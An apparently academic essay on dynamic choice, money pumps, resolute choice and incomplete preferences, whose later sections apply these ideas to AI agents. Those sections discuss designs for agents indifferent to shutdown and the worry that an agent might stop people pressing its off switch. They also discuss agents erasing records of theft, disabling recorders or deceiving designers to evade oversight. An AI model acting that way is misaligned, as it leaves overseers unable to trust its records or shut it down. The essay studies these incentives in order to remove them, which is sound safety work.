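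*Consequentialism* here means the requirement that a choice depend only on what can still happen, not the moral theory of that name. Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, illustrate it with a firm that decides whether to make a product, learns whether its production costs are high or low, and then decides how to market it. Once a consequentialist firm knows that its costs are high, it decides how to market the product without considering what it would have earned with low costs.

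*Dynamic consistency* requires the agent to carry out the plan that it ranked best at the start. Gul and Lantto show how the two conditions lead to the independence axiom of expected utility theory:

1. An agent has to choose between two gambles, p and q, and it chooses p.
2. Now put a chance event before the same choice. With probability α, the agent gets to choose between p and q, and otherwise it gets a third gamble, r. By consequentialism, it still chooses p if it gets the choice.
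3. By dynamic consistency, choosing p must also have been the best plan before the chance event. The agent therefore prefers an α chance of p, and otherwise r, to an α chance of q, and otherwise r.

Mixing p and q with the same third gamble hasn't changed which is better, so the agent's preferences satisfy independence. If they are also continuous, and the agent always prefers a gamble that gives it better chances of good results, then it must maximise expected utility.

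Machina keeps dynamic consistency but rejects consequentialism, which the argument uses in its second step. In Wakker's example, a person refused to hear the result of a draw because she foresaw that, if she had won, she would take a certain 3,000 instead of the 80 percent chance of 4,000 she had planned to take. On Machina's view, she can safely hear the result because, having already borne the risk of losing the draw, she can still take the gamble as planned. If she forgot the draw, however, she would be in the position of someone who had never entered one, and she would take the 3,000.

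Hammond's argument needs a third assumption, which Bradley and Stefánsson call reduction. The agent must rank a plan exactly as it ranks a single gamble with the same possible results, so the order of events can't matter in itself. Sarin and Wakker show that without this requirement, an agent can satisfy both consequentialism and dynamic consistency in a given tree without maximising expected utility. Their example is an agent that has several probability estimates and judges each option by the estimate that makes it look worst.

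Gul and Lantto propose a weaker form of consequentialism. If an agent reaches a point where it has no options that it lacked at the start, and one of its best original options is still available, that option must still be among its best choices. They reason that the agent can hardly be disappointed when its best option is still there. For the preferences they consider, this condition holds exactly when an agent that is indifferent between two gambles is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two.

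The mother violates even this condition. Tossing the coin was her best option, and she could toss it again after it lands heads, but she doesn't want to. Gul and Lantto regard her case as a matter of fairness that arises because she can't divide the treat, and as perhaps less relevant to a theory of choice under uncertainty.

Describing the mother's outcomes more fully would remove the violation. The philosopher Isaac Levi quotes the opening of Hammond's 1988 paper, which calls it "almost unquestioned" that people value acts by their consequences. How much this rules out depends on what counts as a consequence. If "Abigail gets the treat fairly" counts, the mother is a consequentialist. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that she then satisfies the condition formally, though perhaps not the philosophical idea behind it.

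Describing outcomes more fully also makes Hammond's argument harder to apply. In its second step, the same gambles appear in two different decision trees, but "Abigail gets the treat because she won the toss" can't be an outcome in a tree without a toss. The more an outcome includes about how the agent reached it, the fewer trees it can appear in, and the fewer choices consequentialism requires to be the same across trees.

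### Sticking to a plan

Gustafsson relies on a principle close to Hammond's, called *decision-tree separability*. Under this principle, what is rational at a choice point depends only on what can still be reached from it. The mother violates it on Machina's account but not on Gustafsson's, where giving Benjamin the treat after he has lost the toss leads to a different outcome from giving it to him after he has won.

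The principle is central to Gustafsson's money-pump arguments. A *money pump* is a series of trades, each allowed by an agent's preferences, that leaves the agent paying for what it could have kept for free. In his example, a professor has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because it has more prestige for only slightly less money, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges her $20 for each of the three swaps, so she ends up with the full professorship she was first offered and has lost $60.

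If she knows in advance what the dean will offer, she can avoid this version, but the dean has another. He first offers to let her keep the full professorship and end the matter for $20. If she refuses, he offers her the associate post, and if she refuses that too, the assistant post.

She can work backwards from the last offer, where she would take the assistant post because she prefers it to the full professorship. At the offer before it, she would therefore choose between the associate post and the assistant post, and she would take the associate post. So her first choice is between the associate post and the full professorship less $20. She prefers the latter, so she pays $20 for a job she already had.

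Under decision-tree separability, only her preference for the assistant post counts at the last offer, not the fact that she has turned down two other offers to keep the full professorship. *Resolute choice* means following a plan because one has adopted it, even where one would otherwise choose differently. A resolute professor could plan to refuse all three offers, stick to the plan and keep her job for free.

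Gustafsson considers six accounts of how she might do this and rejects them all. In one, she acts against her preference at the last offer. He thinks that would be irrational, because her preferences should already reflect everything she cares about. One reply is that the plan serves her ends, since she gets more by following it than she would have had without it. He thinks this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but at the last offer, following it means giving up a job she prefers.

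She might instead change her preferences when she adopts the plan, so that the assistant post no longer tempts her. Gustafsson replies that having to give up her old preferences to avoid exploitation counts against them. Or the plan might make her unable to accept later offers, as the ropes stopped Odysseus from steering towards the Sirens. But Odysseus had the extra option of being tied to the mast, and the professor has no such option. If she did, the dean could make it too expensive to be worth using.

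A more modest rule is to follow a plan unless one prefers to depart from it. This doesn't help the professor, who prefers to depart. Such rules matter more for agents with incomplete preferences. The professor might also have a higher-order desire to be steadfast. According to Gustafsson, this desire should be counted among her preferences, so the outcomes should include whether she kept to her plan.

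These methods depend on memory to different degrees. A changed preference would still protect the professor if she forgot why she had changed it, and ropes would still hold a sailor who forgot why he was tied up. The other methods work only if she remembers the plan or can work it out again.

### Writing the plan into the outcome

If the outcomes include whether the professor kept to her plan, her choice at the last offer is between the full professorship with her plan kept and the assistant post with her plan broken. She can prefer the first even though she would prefer the assistant post if no plan were involved. Refusing the offer then no longer goes against her preferences, and she doesn't violate decision-tree separability.

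Gustafsson objects that it would be irrational to care about this. Her reason for adopting the plan no longer applies at the last offer, and having adopted it doesn't give her a new reason. He makes a similar objection to a preference not to be exploited. Once she can no longer keep the full professorship for free, the lost opportunity is a *sunk cost*, a loss that nothing she does now can recover. Even at the dean's first offer, she can predict that she won't keep the job for free, so he thinks she should already treat that opportunity as lost.

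This objection doesn't apply to every plan. Bradley and Stefánsson describe a case in which the reason for a plan persists. In a version of the mother example, a third child, Clara, would get 10 units of enjoyment from the treat, while Abigail and Benjamin would each get 9. The mother can give the treat to Clara or toss a coin between the other two. If a half chance of getting the treat is worth √½ as much as the treat itself, the toss is worth about 12.7 in total before the coin lands. That is more than Clara's 10, so the mother tosses the coin.

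The coin lands heads. If only enjoyment counts at this point, the mother should give the treat to Clara, whose enjoyment would be 10 rather than Abigail's 9. But if she was always going to do that, Abigail and Benjamin never had a chance of getting it. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that part of the benefit of a fair chance lasts after the coin has landed, and that the mother would destroy that part by abandoning the plan. She therefore still has a reason to give the treat to Abigail, and she can foresee that she will act on it.

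Gustafsson could accept this, since the mother cares about fairness, not about sticking to a plan for its own sake. The disagreement is then about which past facts give people reasons. A promise to someone else seems to give a reason that a private resolution doesn't, but we can't tell from decision-tree separability which past facts give reasons.

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) questions whether losing out through a series of choices shows that an agent is irrational. It asks whether the agent's attitudes to uncertain prospects are part of its ends or only reflect the prospects' possible outcomes. If they are part of its ends, ending up with less money isn't enough to show that the agent has failed by its own standards.

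### How finely to describe an outcome

Schwarz says in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes* that people who present cases like the mother and the polite guest generally assume that utility is a function of material goods. Without that assumption, one can describe the outcomes more fully. The worry is that a full enough description would make any behaviour consistent.

The professor's preferences, for example, form a circle. But suppose we count having the full professorship when the alternative was the associate post as one outcome, and having it when the alternative was the assistant post as another. Dividing the other two jobs in the same way gives six outcomes instead of three. Her three preferences then have no outcomes in common, so they no longer form a circle. Baccelli and Mongin quote the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who complained in 1968 that with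 this kind of flexibility "no longer is zero the same as zero".

Gustafsson therefore proposes that two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. It is rational to prefer a fair procedure, so a treat the mother gives fairly and one she gives unfairly are different outcomes. If Gustafsson is right that it's irrational to care about having been exploited, "the associate post" and "the associate post, having avoided exploitation" are the same outcome, and the professor can't use the longer description to escape the money pump.

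The philosopher John Broome had proposed a similar principle, that two outcomes are different if and only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. The two principles disagree about outcomes so unlike each other that rationality forbids both preferring one and being indifferent between them. Gustafsson's principle counts such outcomes as different, and he finds it implausible that Broome's counts them as the same.

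One objection to Gustafsson's limit concerns differences too small to notice. Suppose someone can taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with three, but not between one lump and two or between two and three. If rationality requires indifference whenever two cups taste the same, then one lump is the same outcome as two, and two is the same as three, but one isn't the same as three. That is impossible if "the same" has its usual meaning. Gustafsson answers that the drinker can tell the one-lump and two-lump cups apart indirectly, because only the one-lump cup tastes different from the three-lump cup.

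More seriously, the limit relies on a prior view about what it is rational to care about. Two people could accept every axiom of expected utility theory and still disagree about whether it is rational to care about keeping one's plans. They would then describe the outcomes differently and reach opposite verdicts on the resolute professor. Gustafsson acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal decision theory. He cites Broome's argument that the requirements of rationality would have no force without some such restrictions.

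The limit can also excuse people who are confused. Suppose a guest has never thought about politeness and carelessly takes the middle slice one day and the smallest the next. It would be rational to care about politeness, so the outcomes still count as different and his choices look consistent. The philosopher James Dreier raised this objection to principles like Broome's. It applies to Gustafsson's too, because both depend on what someone could rationally care about, not on what this guest does care about. Baccelli and Mongin prefer to start from the person's actual preferences, though these can be hard to discover. One can ask a guest whether he was being polite, but people choosing between complicated gambles may not be able to say how they distinguish the results.

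Baccelli and Mongin also argue that redescribing the options can save a rule from a counterexample without explaining the choices. Sen's guest seemed to break the rule that if someone chooses an option from a large set, they should also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it. Once the description of each slice includes the other slices on offer, his two sets have no options in common. The rule then never applies, so it permits his polite choices without giving any reason to expect them.

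New descriptions of outcomes are also often incomplete. Theorists sometimes explain a preference for a guaranteed prize by adding regret to the outcome in which someone gambles and gets nothing. But someone who takes the guaranteed prize may also regret it on learning that the gamble would have paid more. If a description includes regret in the first case, it should include it in the second, and regret might then no longer explain the preference.

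### The past event or its present trace

Gustafsson's final outcomes include everything the agent cares about, which may be past events or their present traces. The mother may care that she tossed a coin and followed the result, or that her children believe she tossed one, a belief she can produce without tossing a coin.

Suppose a fair result is again worth 10 to the mother and an unfair one 6. Finding a coin and tossing it reduces the value by 1, and pretending to have tossed one reduces it by 0.5.

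| What the mother does | If she values a real toss | If she values the children's belief in a toss |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses and abides by the result | 9 | 9 |
| Openly gives the treat to Benjamin | 6 | 6 |
| Gives it to Benjamin and pretends that he won a toss | 5.5 | 9.5 |

A mother who values a real coin toss will find a coin, while one who values her children's belief that she tossed one will pretend. The children might describe both as caring about fairness, and neither Sen's distinction nor Gustafsson's limit would show the difference between them. It may be rational to care about being fair and about seeming fair, so each can be part of an outcome.

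Sen's comprehensive outcomes include how someone actually chose, which is a fact about the past. An agent whose utility depends on that fact has a utility over histories, even if a theorist calls the comprehensive outcome a "final outcome". Erasing the evidence wouldn't change how the agent chose, so it has no direct incentive to do so. If the outcome instead includes a memory, a feeling of regret or a reputation, the agent may be able to raise its utility by changing it.

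It isn't always obvious whether someone cares only about what they end up with or also about how they got there. In *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, Doody considers a person who pays a nickel to trade a banana for an apple, then another nickel to trade back. He suggests that people want to be able to tell flattering but plausible stories about themselves, and that the two trades look irrational because the person missed a chance to hide something unflattering. If they had stopped after the first trade, they could have claimed to want the apple.

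If people stick to their plans because they care about the story they can tell now, destroying the evidence of the first trade could protect that story as well as refusing the second trade would. A person who cares about not having paid twice for the same banana gains nothing by destroying the evidence, because they have still paid both nickels.

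## Choice rules that depend on remembering earlier options

The professor whose preferences ran in a circle could keep her job without paying only by refusing a post she preferred. An agent can also end up worse off because it doesn't rank some of its options against each other. A plan can protect this agent too, without ever making it choose something it likes less, but the agent has to remember what it has already turned down.

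### Three options and two swaps

*Incomplete preferences* leave some pairs of options unranked, meaning that neither option is better and they are not equally good. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) describes someone who prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either of them. If pistachio and plain mint were equally good, mint with chips would be better than pistachio. It isn't, so pistachio is unranked against both. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give pistachio the same number as two flavours whose numbers differ.

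Let A be mint with chips, A− plain mint and B pistachio. The money pump against such preferences has two steps:

1. The agent holds A, and someone offers B for it. The two are unranked, so the agent may accept.
2. The agent now holds B, and someone offers A− for it. These are unranked too, so the agent may accept again.

The agent ends up with A−, although it could have kept A. But its preferences don't force it to accept either offer. If it tosses a coin each time, it keeps A half the time and ends up with B or A− a quarter of the time each. In his book on money pumps, Gustafsson concedes that this is a poor scheme for an exploiter, who may end up only trading B for A.

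He therefore constructs a longer version. Suppose now that A− is A with one coin less, A−− is A with two coins less, and B− is B with one coin less. The agent starts with A and gets these offers in order, each of which ends the matter if it accepts:

1. Take A−.
2. Take A−−.
3. Take B.
4. Choose between A and B−.

Gustafsson assumes that a rational agent takes precautions, meaning it won't pass up a sure option if doing so could lead to something worse and couldn't lead to anything better. At the third offer, refusing could lead to B−, so the agent would take B. At the second offer, it is in effect choosing between A−− and B, which are unranked, so it might take either. At the first offer, refusing could therefore lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, and couldn't lead to anything better than A−. So the agent takes A−, paying a coin, when it could have kept A by refusing three times.

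### A rule that looks back

In 2023 Thornley proposed that an agent should never choose an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. This rule blocks both versions. In the short version, an agent that swaps A for B has turned down A. It then refuses to swap B for A−, because A− is worse than A, and keeps B, which is not worse than A.

In the long version, an agent that refuses A− can't later take A−−, and one that refuses B can't later take B−. So the agent can safely refuse the first offer, knowing that it will end up with A or B without having paid anything.

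The agent's preferences are only about ice cream and coins, but its choices depend on its history. Take two agents with the same preferences, both holding pistachio. One gave up mint with chips to get it and refuses plain mint. The other has had pistachio all along and may accept. A utility over final states can't explain the difference, because the two agents are choosing between the same final states. The difference comes from the choice rule, which is path-dependent even though the goal is not. (Splitting states by their history, as Wentworth does with his traveller's two New Yorks, would turn it back into a difference between states.)

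Now suppose that the agent swaps A for B and then forgets A. Its preferences and rule haven't changed, but it no longer knows of any option it has turned down, so the rule can't protect it from the money pump. When someone offers A−, the agent is free to accept, and if it decides by tossing a coin, it has an even chance of ending up with plain mint.

### Whether the agent would want to forget

An agent whose utility penalises a record has a reason to forget it. A short argument shows that an agent following Thornley's rule normally has no reason to forget whatever triggers the rule, even though the rule forbids some choices.

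Suppose the agent turned down X and now holds B, which is not worse than X. The rule cannot block an option Z that is better than B. It blocks Z only if X is better than Z. Since Z is better than B, X would then be better than B by transitivity, which contradicts the assumption that B is not worse than X.

So the rule never blocks a strict improvement on what the agent has. Forgetting X would only permit swaps for things no better than B, so the agent would gain nothing by forgetting it. The same holds for any number of rejected options, as long as B isn't worse than any of them.

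The agent can also have a reason to protect its memory, though the two-step pump doesn't show it. Once the agent holds B, moving to A− is not a loss by its own preferences, because A− is worse only than A, which is gone. But suppose a third offer follows, for B−, a smaller scoop of pistachio that is unranked against plain mint, and the agent accepts every swap that its preferences and the rule permit. If it remembers A, it refuses both A− and B− and keeps B. If after each swap it forgets what it gave up, it goes from B to A− to B−, which is worse than B. An agent that foresees this would make some sacrifice to keep its memory.

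The derivation assumes that the agent is not already worse off than it could have been, but bad luck can make that false. Suppose an agent turns down a guaranteed 6 for an even chance of 15 or nothing, and gets nothing. Someone then unexpectedly offers it 4. Read literally, the rule forbids taking the 4 because it is worse than the 6, so the agent would gain 4 by forgetting the 6. Thornley's argument for the rule assumes that the agent knows in advance which offers are coming and can predict its own later choices. An agent facing chance events has to compare whole gambles at the start and needs a rule that doesn't treat an unlucky result as a forbidden choice.

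### A missing memory or a missing reason

A reader of Gustafsson's book objected in an online forum to decision-tree separability, the principle that options an agent can no longer reach are irrelevant to its choice. The reader asked why money-pump arguments assume that agents have no memory, and why an agent couldn't look over all the offers, choose an ending in which it hasn't paid for nothing, and remember to aim for it.

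In his comments on Thornley's rule, Gustafsson denies that his argument depends on the agent forgetting A. At the second offer, the agent can have only B or A−, and A− is not worse than B. In his view, even an agent that remembers A has no reason to rule out A−, because it should no longer matter to the agent that it could have had A earlier.

If he is right, wiping the agent's memory of A removes nothing the agent should have used. A rational agent would then treat the second offer the same way with or without the memory, unless it could learn something from the memory about its remaining options, as the tea drinker learned something about his acquaintance from the offer of cocaine. Under Thornley's rule, the memory matters even when it carries no such information.

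Gustafsson adds that the rule is not new. His book discusses it as the more modest form of resolute choice, the one that didn't help the professor. He also points out that wanting to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify the rule, because an agent could avoid them equally well by completing its preferences. That is true, but it also limits his own argument. If either remedy works, the pump alone doesn't show that the agent has to complete its preferences, so his argument also needs separability to rule out the other remedy.

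Separability is easier to defend in the professor's case, because sticking to the plan means turning down a job she prefers, while the agent with the ice cream turns down only an unranked option. Gustafsson replies in the book that if the agent doesn't prefer keeping to the plan, it is hard to see why departing from it would be irrational. But it is just as hard to see why keeping to it would be irrational, and Thornley's argument requires only that keeping to the plan be permissible.

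Thornley says that for people designing artificial agents, it matters whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it, which it clearly can, and it matters little whether resolute choice is irrational in Gustafsson's sense. Gustafsson doesn't see why separability should be less plausible for artificial agents than for others. That may be right if separability is a claim about rationality. But such a claim doesn't by itself support the prediction that capable agents will complete their preferences, because an agent could be irrational by this standard and still never lose anything to an exploiter.

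### Comparing whole plans

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a formal version of this defence that also handles chance. Under its rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent first sets aside every plan that is unacceptable by its present preferences. It may then pick any remaining plan that wasn't strictly worse than another remaining plan at an earlier point. The past therefore matters only when choosing among plans that are acceptable now. The unlucky gambler can take the 4, because getting nothing is no longer acceptable once someone offers 4.

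Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. He proves that agents following his rule are invulnerable under three ways of choosing over time:

- An agent that makes a new plan at every step is invulnerable as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
- An agent that works backwards from its predicted later choices is invulnerable even without that condition.
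- An agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it is invulnerable almost by definition.

The proofs don't need full transitivity. It is enough that the agent's preferences never run in a circle that includes a strict preference.

An agent that avoids every loss this way might gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls trammelling. This can happen when the agent gets offers it didn't expect. If it has swapped A for B and then unexpectedly gets the chance to take A−, his extended rule requires it to keep B, so it no longer chooses freely between two unranked options. He proves that trammelling never happens if the surprises are only new chances to choose among the old options.

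If new options do appear, he gives a limit on how far trammelling can go. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent ranks every two options in the same class but no two options from different classes. Then the agent can always still choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes. With a class of mints and a class of pistachios, the best mint and the best pistachio stay open. The result doesn't quite fit Thornley's ice cream buyer, who would prefer pistachio to mint with raisins. That buyer ranks pistachio against one mint but not against another, so the flavours don't divide into separate classes.

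Wentworth objected in a comment that the rule just moves all the trammelling to the start. The agent somehow picks one of its acceptable plans, and from then on it behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He was thinking of a machine that should be neutral about whether someone presses its off switch. If the machine picks a plan in which nobody presses the switch, it might actively stop people from pressing the switch.

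Petersen distinguishes what an agent may choose from what it does choose. He describes a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay. Wentworth replies that, for a machine with an off switch, its actual behavior is what counts.

Memory loss would distinguish an agent that has come to prefer an option from one that is only following a plan. If a mule following a plan to reach the hay forgot halfway which way it was going, it might turn towards the water, while a mule that preferred hay would carry on. An agent that has come to prefer B to A− will likewise refuse A− even after it forgets A, but an agent that was only following a plan may accept it.

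### A contract about pizza

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them. They treat the agent as a committee of two, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto any swap. Leaving out two toppings on which they agree, their utilities are:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
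| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either, so their committee leaves it unranked. The committee keeps the pizza it has unless both members prefer the new one. This rule needs no memory of earlier options, because the committee only has to know which pizza it has now. The rule also blocks the ice cream pump at the first step, since an agent that follows it never swaps A for B.

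The rule can miss gains, though. Suppose the committee is equally likely to start with mushroom, which it can swap only for anchovy, or with anchovy, which it can swap only for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second, so they end up with mushroom or anchovy. John's expected utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. If they sign a contract in advance to give up both vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, and their expected utilities rise to 2 and 2.5.

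The contract has to change if one kind of offer is more common. Suppose the committee starts with mushroom only a quarter of the time. Giving up both vetoes would then lower David's expected utility from 2.5 to 2.25, because he would lose too much anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. If John gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability one third, they get anchovy as often as before, and they get pepperoni instead of mushroom. David's expected utility rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

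They argue that this works whenever one option is better than another and a third is unranked against both. Agents would therefore keep signing such contracts until no such cases remained, and a utility function could then represent their preferences. They list several weaknesses in the argument. The committee looks ahead when it signs the contract but ignores future offers when it trades. If John and David disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no contract that both will accept. A pizza's usefulness for later swaps can also change with time and new information, and the contract then has to specify a policy instead of a fixed ranking.

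Thornley replied that the argument works only against agents that trade by veto. An agent that looks ahead will swap mushroom for anchovy if it can then swap anchovy for pepperoni, without needing to rank anchovy against either. If it doesn't know about the later swap, it will miss the pepperoni without knowing it, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth answered that real agents often look ahead without knowing which offers will come. Thornley responded that such an agent can treat each choice as a gamble over possible later offers and avoid any gamble that is worse than another available one.

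The committee could use this approach too. Before it knows which pizza it will start with, it can compare whole plans, see that always swapping is better for both members than never swapping, and adopt the swapping plan without a contract. But it then has to remember the plan. If it starts with a mushroom pizza and has forgotten that it might have started with a different one, it has no reason to swap, because it doesn't rank the two toppings. A committee that has completed its preferences swaps anyway, because it now ranks anchovy above mushroom.

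Completing one's preferences is therefore partly a substitute for memory. An agent that can rely on its memory can avoid losses without completing its preferences, but one that expects to forget its plans may have good reason to complete them. Thornley also admits that an agent may have no reason to keep its preferences incomplete, since if it comes to prefer pistachio to plain mint, it will make choices that its earlier self wouldn't have minded.

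### Ranking whole trajectories

Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to design artificial agents that don't resist being shut down. In his 2025 proposal, the agent ranks whole *trajectories*, sequences of states and actions that last until someone shuts it down. It has preferences only between trajectories of the same length. If its task is to earn money for its user, it prefers earning 20 to earning 10 when both trajectories last five steps. It has no preference between a five-step trajectory and a fifty-step one, however much it earns in either.

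This lack of preference remains however much either option is improved or worsened, unlike the ice cream buyer's. All trajectories of one length can therefore form a class of the kind in Petersen's theorem. Thornley argues that such an agent won't make sacrifices to change when it is shut down. He also proves that, under some further conditions, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probability of each trajectory length, much like a person who is certain that they can't affect when they will die.

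He notes that once such an agent is in use, its preferences are in fact complete. He counts two gambles as having the same length if they give nonzero probability to exactly the same lengths. If shutdown is possible at every step whatever the agent does, all the options it actually faces have the same length in this sense. The agent then has no unranked options, which the money pump for incomplete preferences requires.

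The training method depends on the agent forgetting its earlier choices. Thornley defines an agent as lacking a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. To train this behaviour, designers give the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, and they keep it from observing or remembering the lengths it chose before. In a simplified version, the agent chooses a short or a long trajectory twice and gets a reward of 1 only if the two choices differ. An agent that remembered its first choice could always get the reward by choosing short and then long. If it can't remember and chooses long with probability p each time, it succeeds with probability 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of one half at p = 1/2.

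An agent that could leave itself a note about its first choice would double its expected reward in this example and would no longer need to choose at random. The designers therefore have to make sure it can't store the lengths anywhere, including in its surroundings.

Ranking trajectories doesn't make an agent care how it gets its results. Thornley gives the example of an agent that compares same-length trajectories only by the user's final bank balance. It has no preference for earning the money over stealing it if the balance ends up the same. It also can't change a trajectory's length by forgetting part of it, because the length is the number of steps that actually happen before shutdown.

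## Ways to remove the incentive to erase, and their costs

Thornley's agent is willing to steal. A designer who objects to theft and doesn't want the agent to destroy the evidence could define the agent's utility over true histories, forbid it to delete anything, or make it indifferent to what the records contain.

### Valuing the true history

A utility over true histories gives an agent no reward for erasing a record, because the theft stays in the history even if the agent erases the till roll. This assumes that someone can apply the utility to what really happened. An agent choosing its next action largely can, because it knows which action it is considering. Anyone who judges the agent afterwards has only the records, and so does the agent once it has forgotten.

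Suppose an agent works in a shop, and a day's work is worth 2 if the agent was honest and 0 if it stole. It steals on 20 days out of 100. The roll would show every theft, but on 15 of those 20 days the agent swaps in a clean one. The owner therefore finds a clean roll on 95 days, and the agent was honest on 80 of them.

| What happened | True utility | Estimate if the owner trusts the roll | Estimate if she allows for swaps |
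|---|---|---|---|
| Honest day | 2 | 2 | 1.68 |
| Theft, roll left in place | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Theft, roll swapped | 0 | 2 | 1.68 |

The owner has the right utility function in both columns. If she trusts the roll, her estimates average 1.9, although the true average is 1.6. If she allows for swaps, her estimates are right on average, but she undervalues every honest day and overvalues every day with a hidden theft. If the agent swapped the roll after every theft, she would estimate 1.6 every day and learn nothing from looking at the roll.

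The agent's later self can make the same mistakes. Suppose that the next morning it has forgotten the previous day and has to decide whether to put a coin back in the till. Putting one back loses 1, while leaving a theft unrepaired loses 10. If it trusts a clean roll, it keeps the coin, and after a hidden theft it loses 10. If it allows for swaps, its expected loss from keeping the coin is 10 × 15/95, or about 1.58. This is more than the 1 it loses by putting one back, so it puts one back even though it was probably honest.

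A wrong estimate can create an incentive to erase when someone uses it to reward or train the agent. In the two-worlds case, a judge might apply the right utility over histories but assume that a world without traces of a massacre never had one. She would give 0 for staying, −90 for moving, and 9 for moving and erasing. The utility that penalizes the record gives the same scores, so an agent that aims at her scores will move and erase. An agent that plans with the history utility, using its present model of the world, doesn't have this incentive. But if its designers can give it that utility only by rewarding it, their rewards can go wrong in the same way as the judge's scores.

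A reader of *consequentialism and corrigibility*, an online post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, was more hopeful about records. The reader imagined a logbook that records every event as it happens, so that a goal about the logbook's contents far in the future could replace a goal about the events. The reader thought the real world is full of records, and that nobody could alter all of them consistently and in secret.

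Byrnes replied with two limiting cases. If the agent can hack the logbook, it will. If the logbook is perfect and nobody can breach it, the agent in effect has a goal about the history, and the logbook is just the way its designers gave it that goal. He also accepted that, because the laws of physics are time-reversible, a ranking of exact final states is equivalent to a ranking of histories. He called this an irrelevant technicality, since a preference for telling the truth would become an unfathomably complicated preference about the positions of atoms. The shop owner can't read the day's events from the positions of atoms, so she still needs the roll.

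### Forbidding deletion

If the agent's own memory is the record at risk, designers can try to make deletion impossible. Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, includes such a rule in the design of an "oblivious agent", which doesn't know its own goal. The design has three constraints:

1. The agent can't examine or change part of its utility function. It can only submit a possible state to this hidden part and get a score back.
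2. Once it has chosen an action, it forgets the score of the state it chose. It still remembers which states it has been in.
3. It can't delete anything from its memory on its own.

The agent's total score is its hidden score minus a penalty for what it knows about the hidden function. The ban on deletion makes that penalty permanent. Suppose only the final score counts, and learning the hidden function would let the agent raise its hidden score by 5 points but add a penalty of 8. If the agent could delete the knowledge after using it, at a loss of 1 point, it would end up 4 points ahead. Since it can't, learning the function would leave it 3 points behind, so it has no reason to try.

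Garcia argues that such an agent will try to do what its designers want. If it misbehaves, they will explain what it did wrong, and the explanation will reveal something about the hidden function. The agent can avoid the penalty for this revelation by working out what the designers intend and doing it.

This argument depends on the designers finding out. Suppose a bad state has a hidden score of 10 and a state that the designers approve of has a hidden score of 4. If they always notice the bad state, any charge above 6 keeps the agent out of it. If the agent can deceive them with probability p, the charge K has to satisfy

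(1 − p)K > 6.

At p = 0.9 the charge has to be above 60, and at p = 0.99 above 600. Garcia points out that some charge is large enough for any p below 1, and doubts that a real agent could ever be certain of success. But designers have to fix the charge in advance, and whatever charge they choose, the agent does better by deceiving if p is high enough. The agent could raise p by burning papers or wiping a camera, because the ban on deletion covers only its own memory.

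The ban also doesn't require the agent to record anything. In the two-worlds case, suppose the killing would be recorded only in the agent's memory, and the agent can't delete that record but can switch off its recorder beforehand at a loss of 1. Moving with the recorder off then scores 9, the same as moving and erasing. The oblivious agent relies on this kind of avoidance, keeping knowledge of its goal out of its memory by choosing not to think about it.

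To close this gap, the designers would have to make recording automatic, as it is in Hutter's model. Even then, an agent that can add notes of its own could follow a true entry with a false correction, or bury it under thousands of other entries. It could also persuade a person to delete the entry. Garcia notes a related danger, that the agent might find it easier to change what people want than to do what they want, and leaves it for further work.

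A memory that never loses anything also takes up more and more space. An agent that can't forget misses the gains forgetting can bring. For example, the buyer who could read the spy's list only by committing to forget it couldn't read it at all, and would miss out on his gain of 40.

### Taking away the interest in the record

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the agent's incentive to influence delicate parts of the world, rather than find a better reward. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are one example.

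The "path" in their title is a route along the arrows of a causal diagram, not a sequence of events in time. Such a diagram has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable exactly when some route leads from its action through that variable to its reward. Path-specific objectives remove the routes through the delicate variable, Z, from the agent's calculations. The designer picks a default action, d, and the score of any action a becomes

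the expected utility if the agent takes a, but Z has the value it would have had under d.

In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way.

Under the path-specific objective, the agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. It therefore sees no benefit in pushing the person into the river and takes the long way round, for a reward of 1. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. When the agent acted at random a tenth of the time, its average reward was 1.43, because it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way.

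The paper applies the method to rewards that an agent could tamper with and to users' preferences. Applying it to records of wrongdoing is an inference, and the result may be disappointing. If the utility function subtracts 100 for a record of the massacre, and the default action is to stay in w1, the agent always calculates as if there were no record.

| Option | With the record's real effect | With the record held at its default |
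|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 |
| Move | −90 | 10 |
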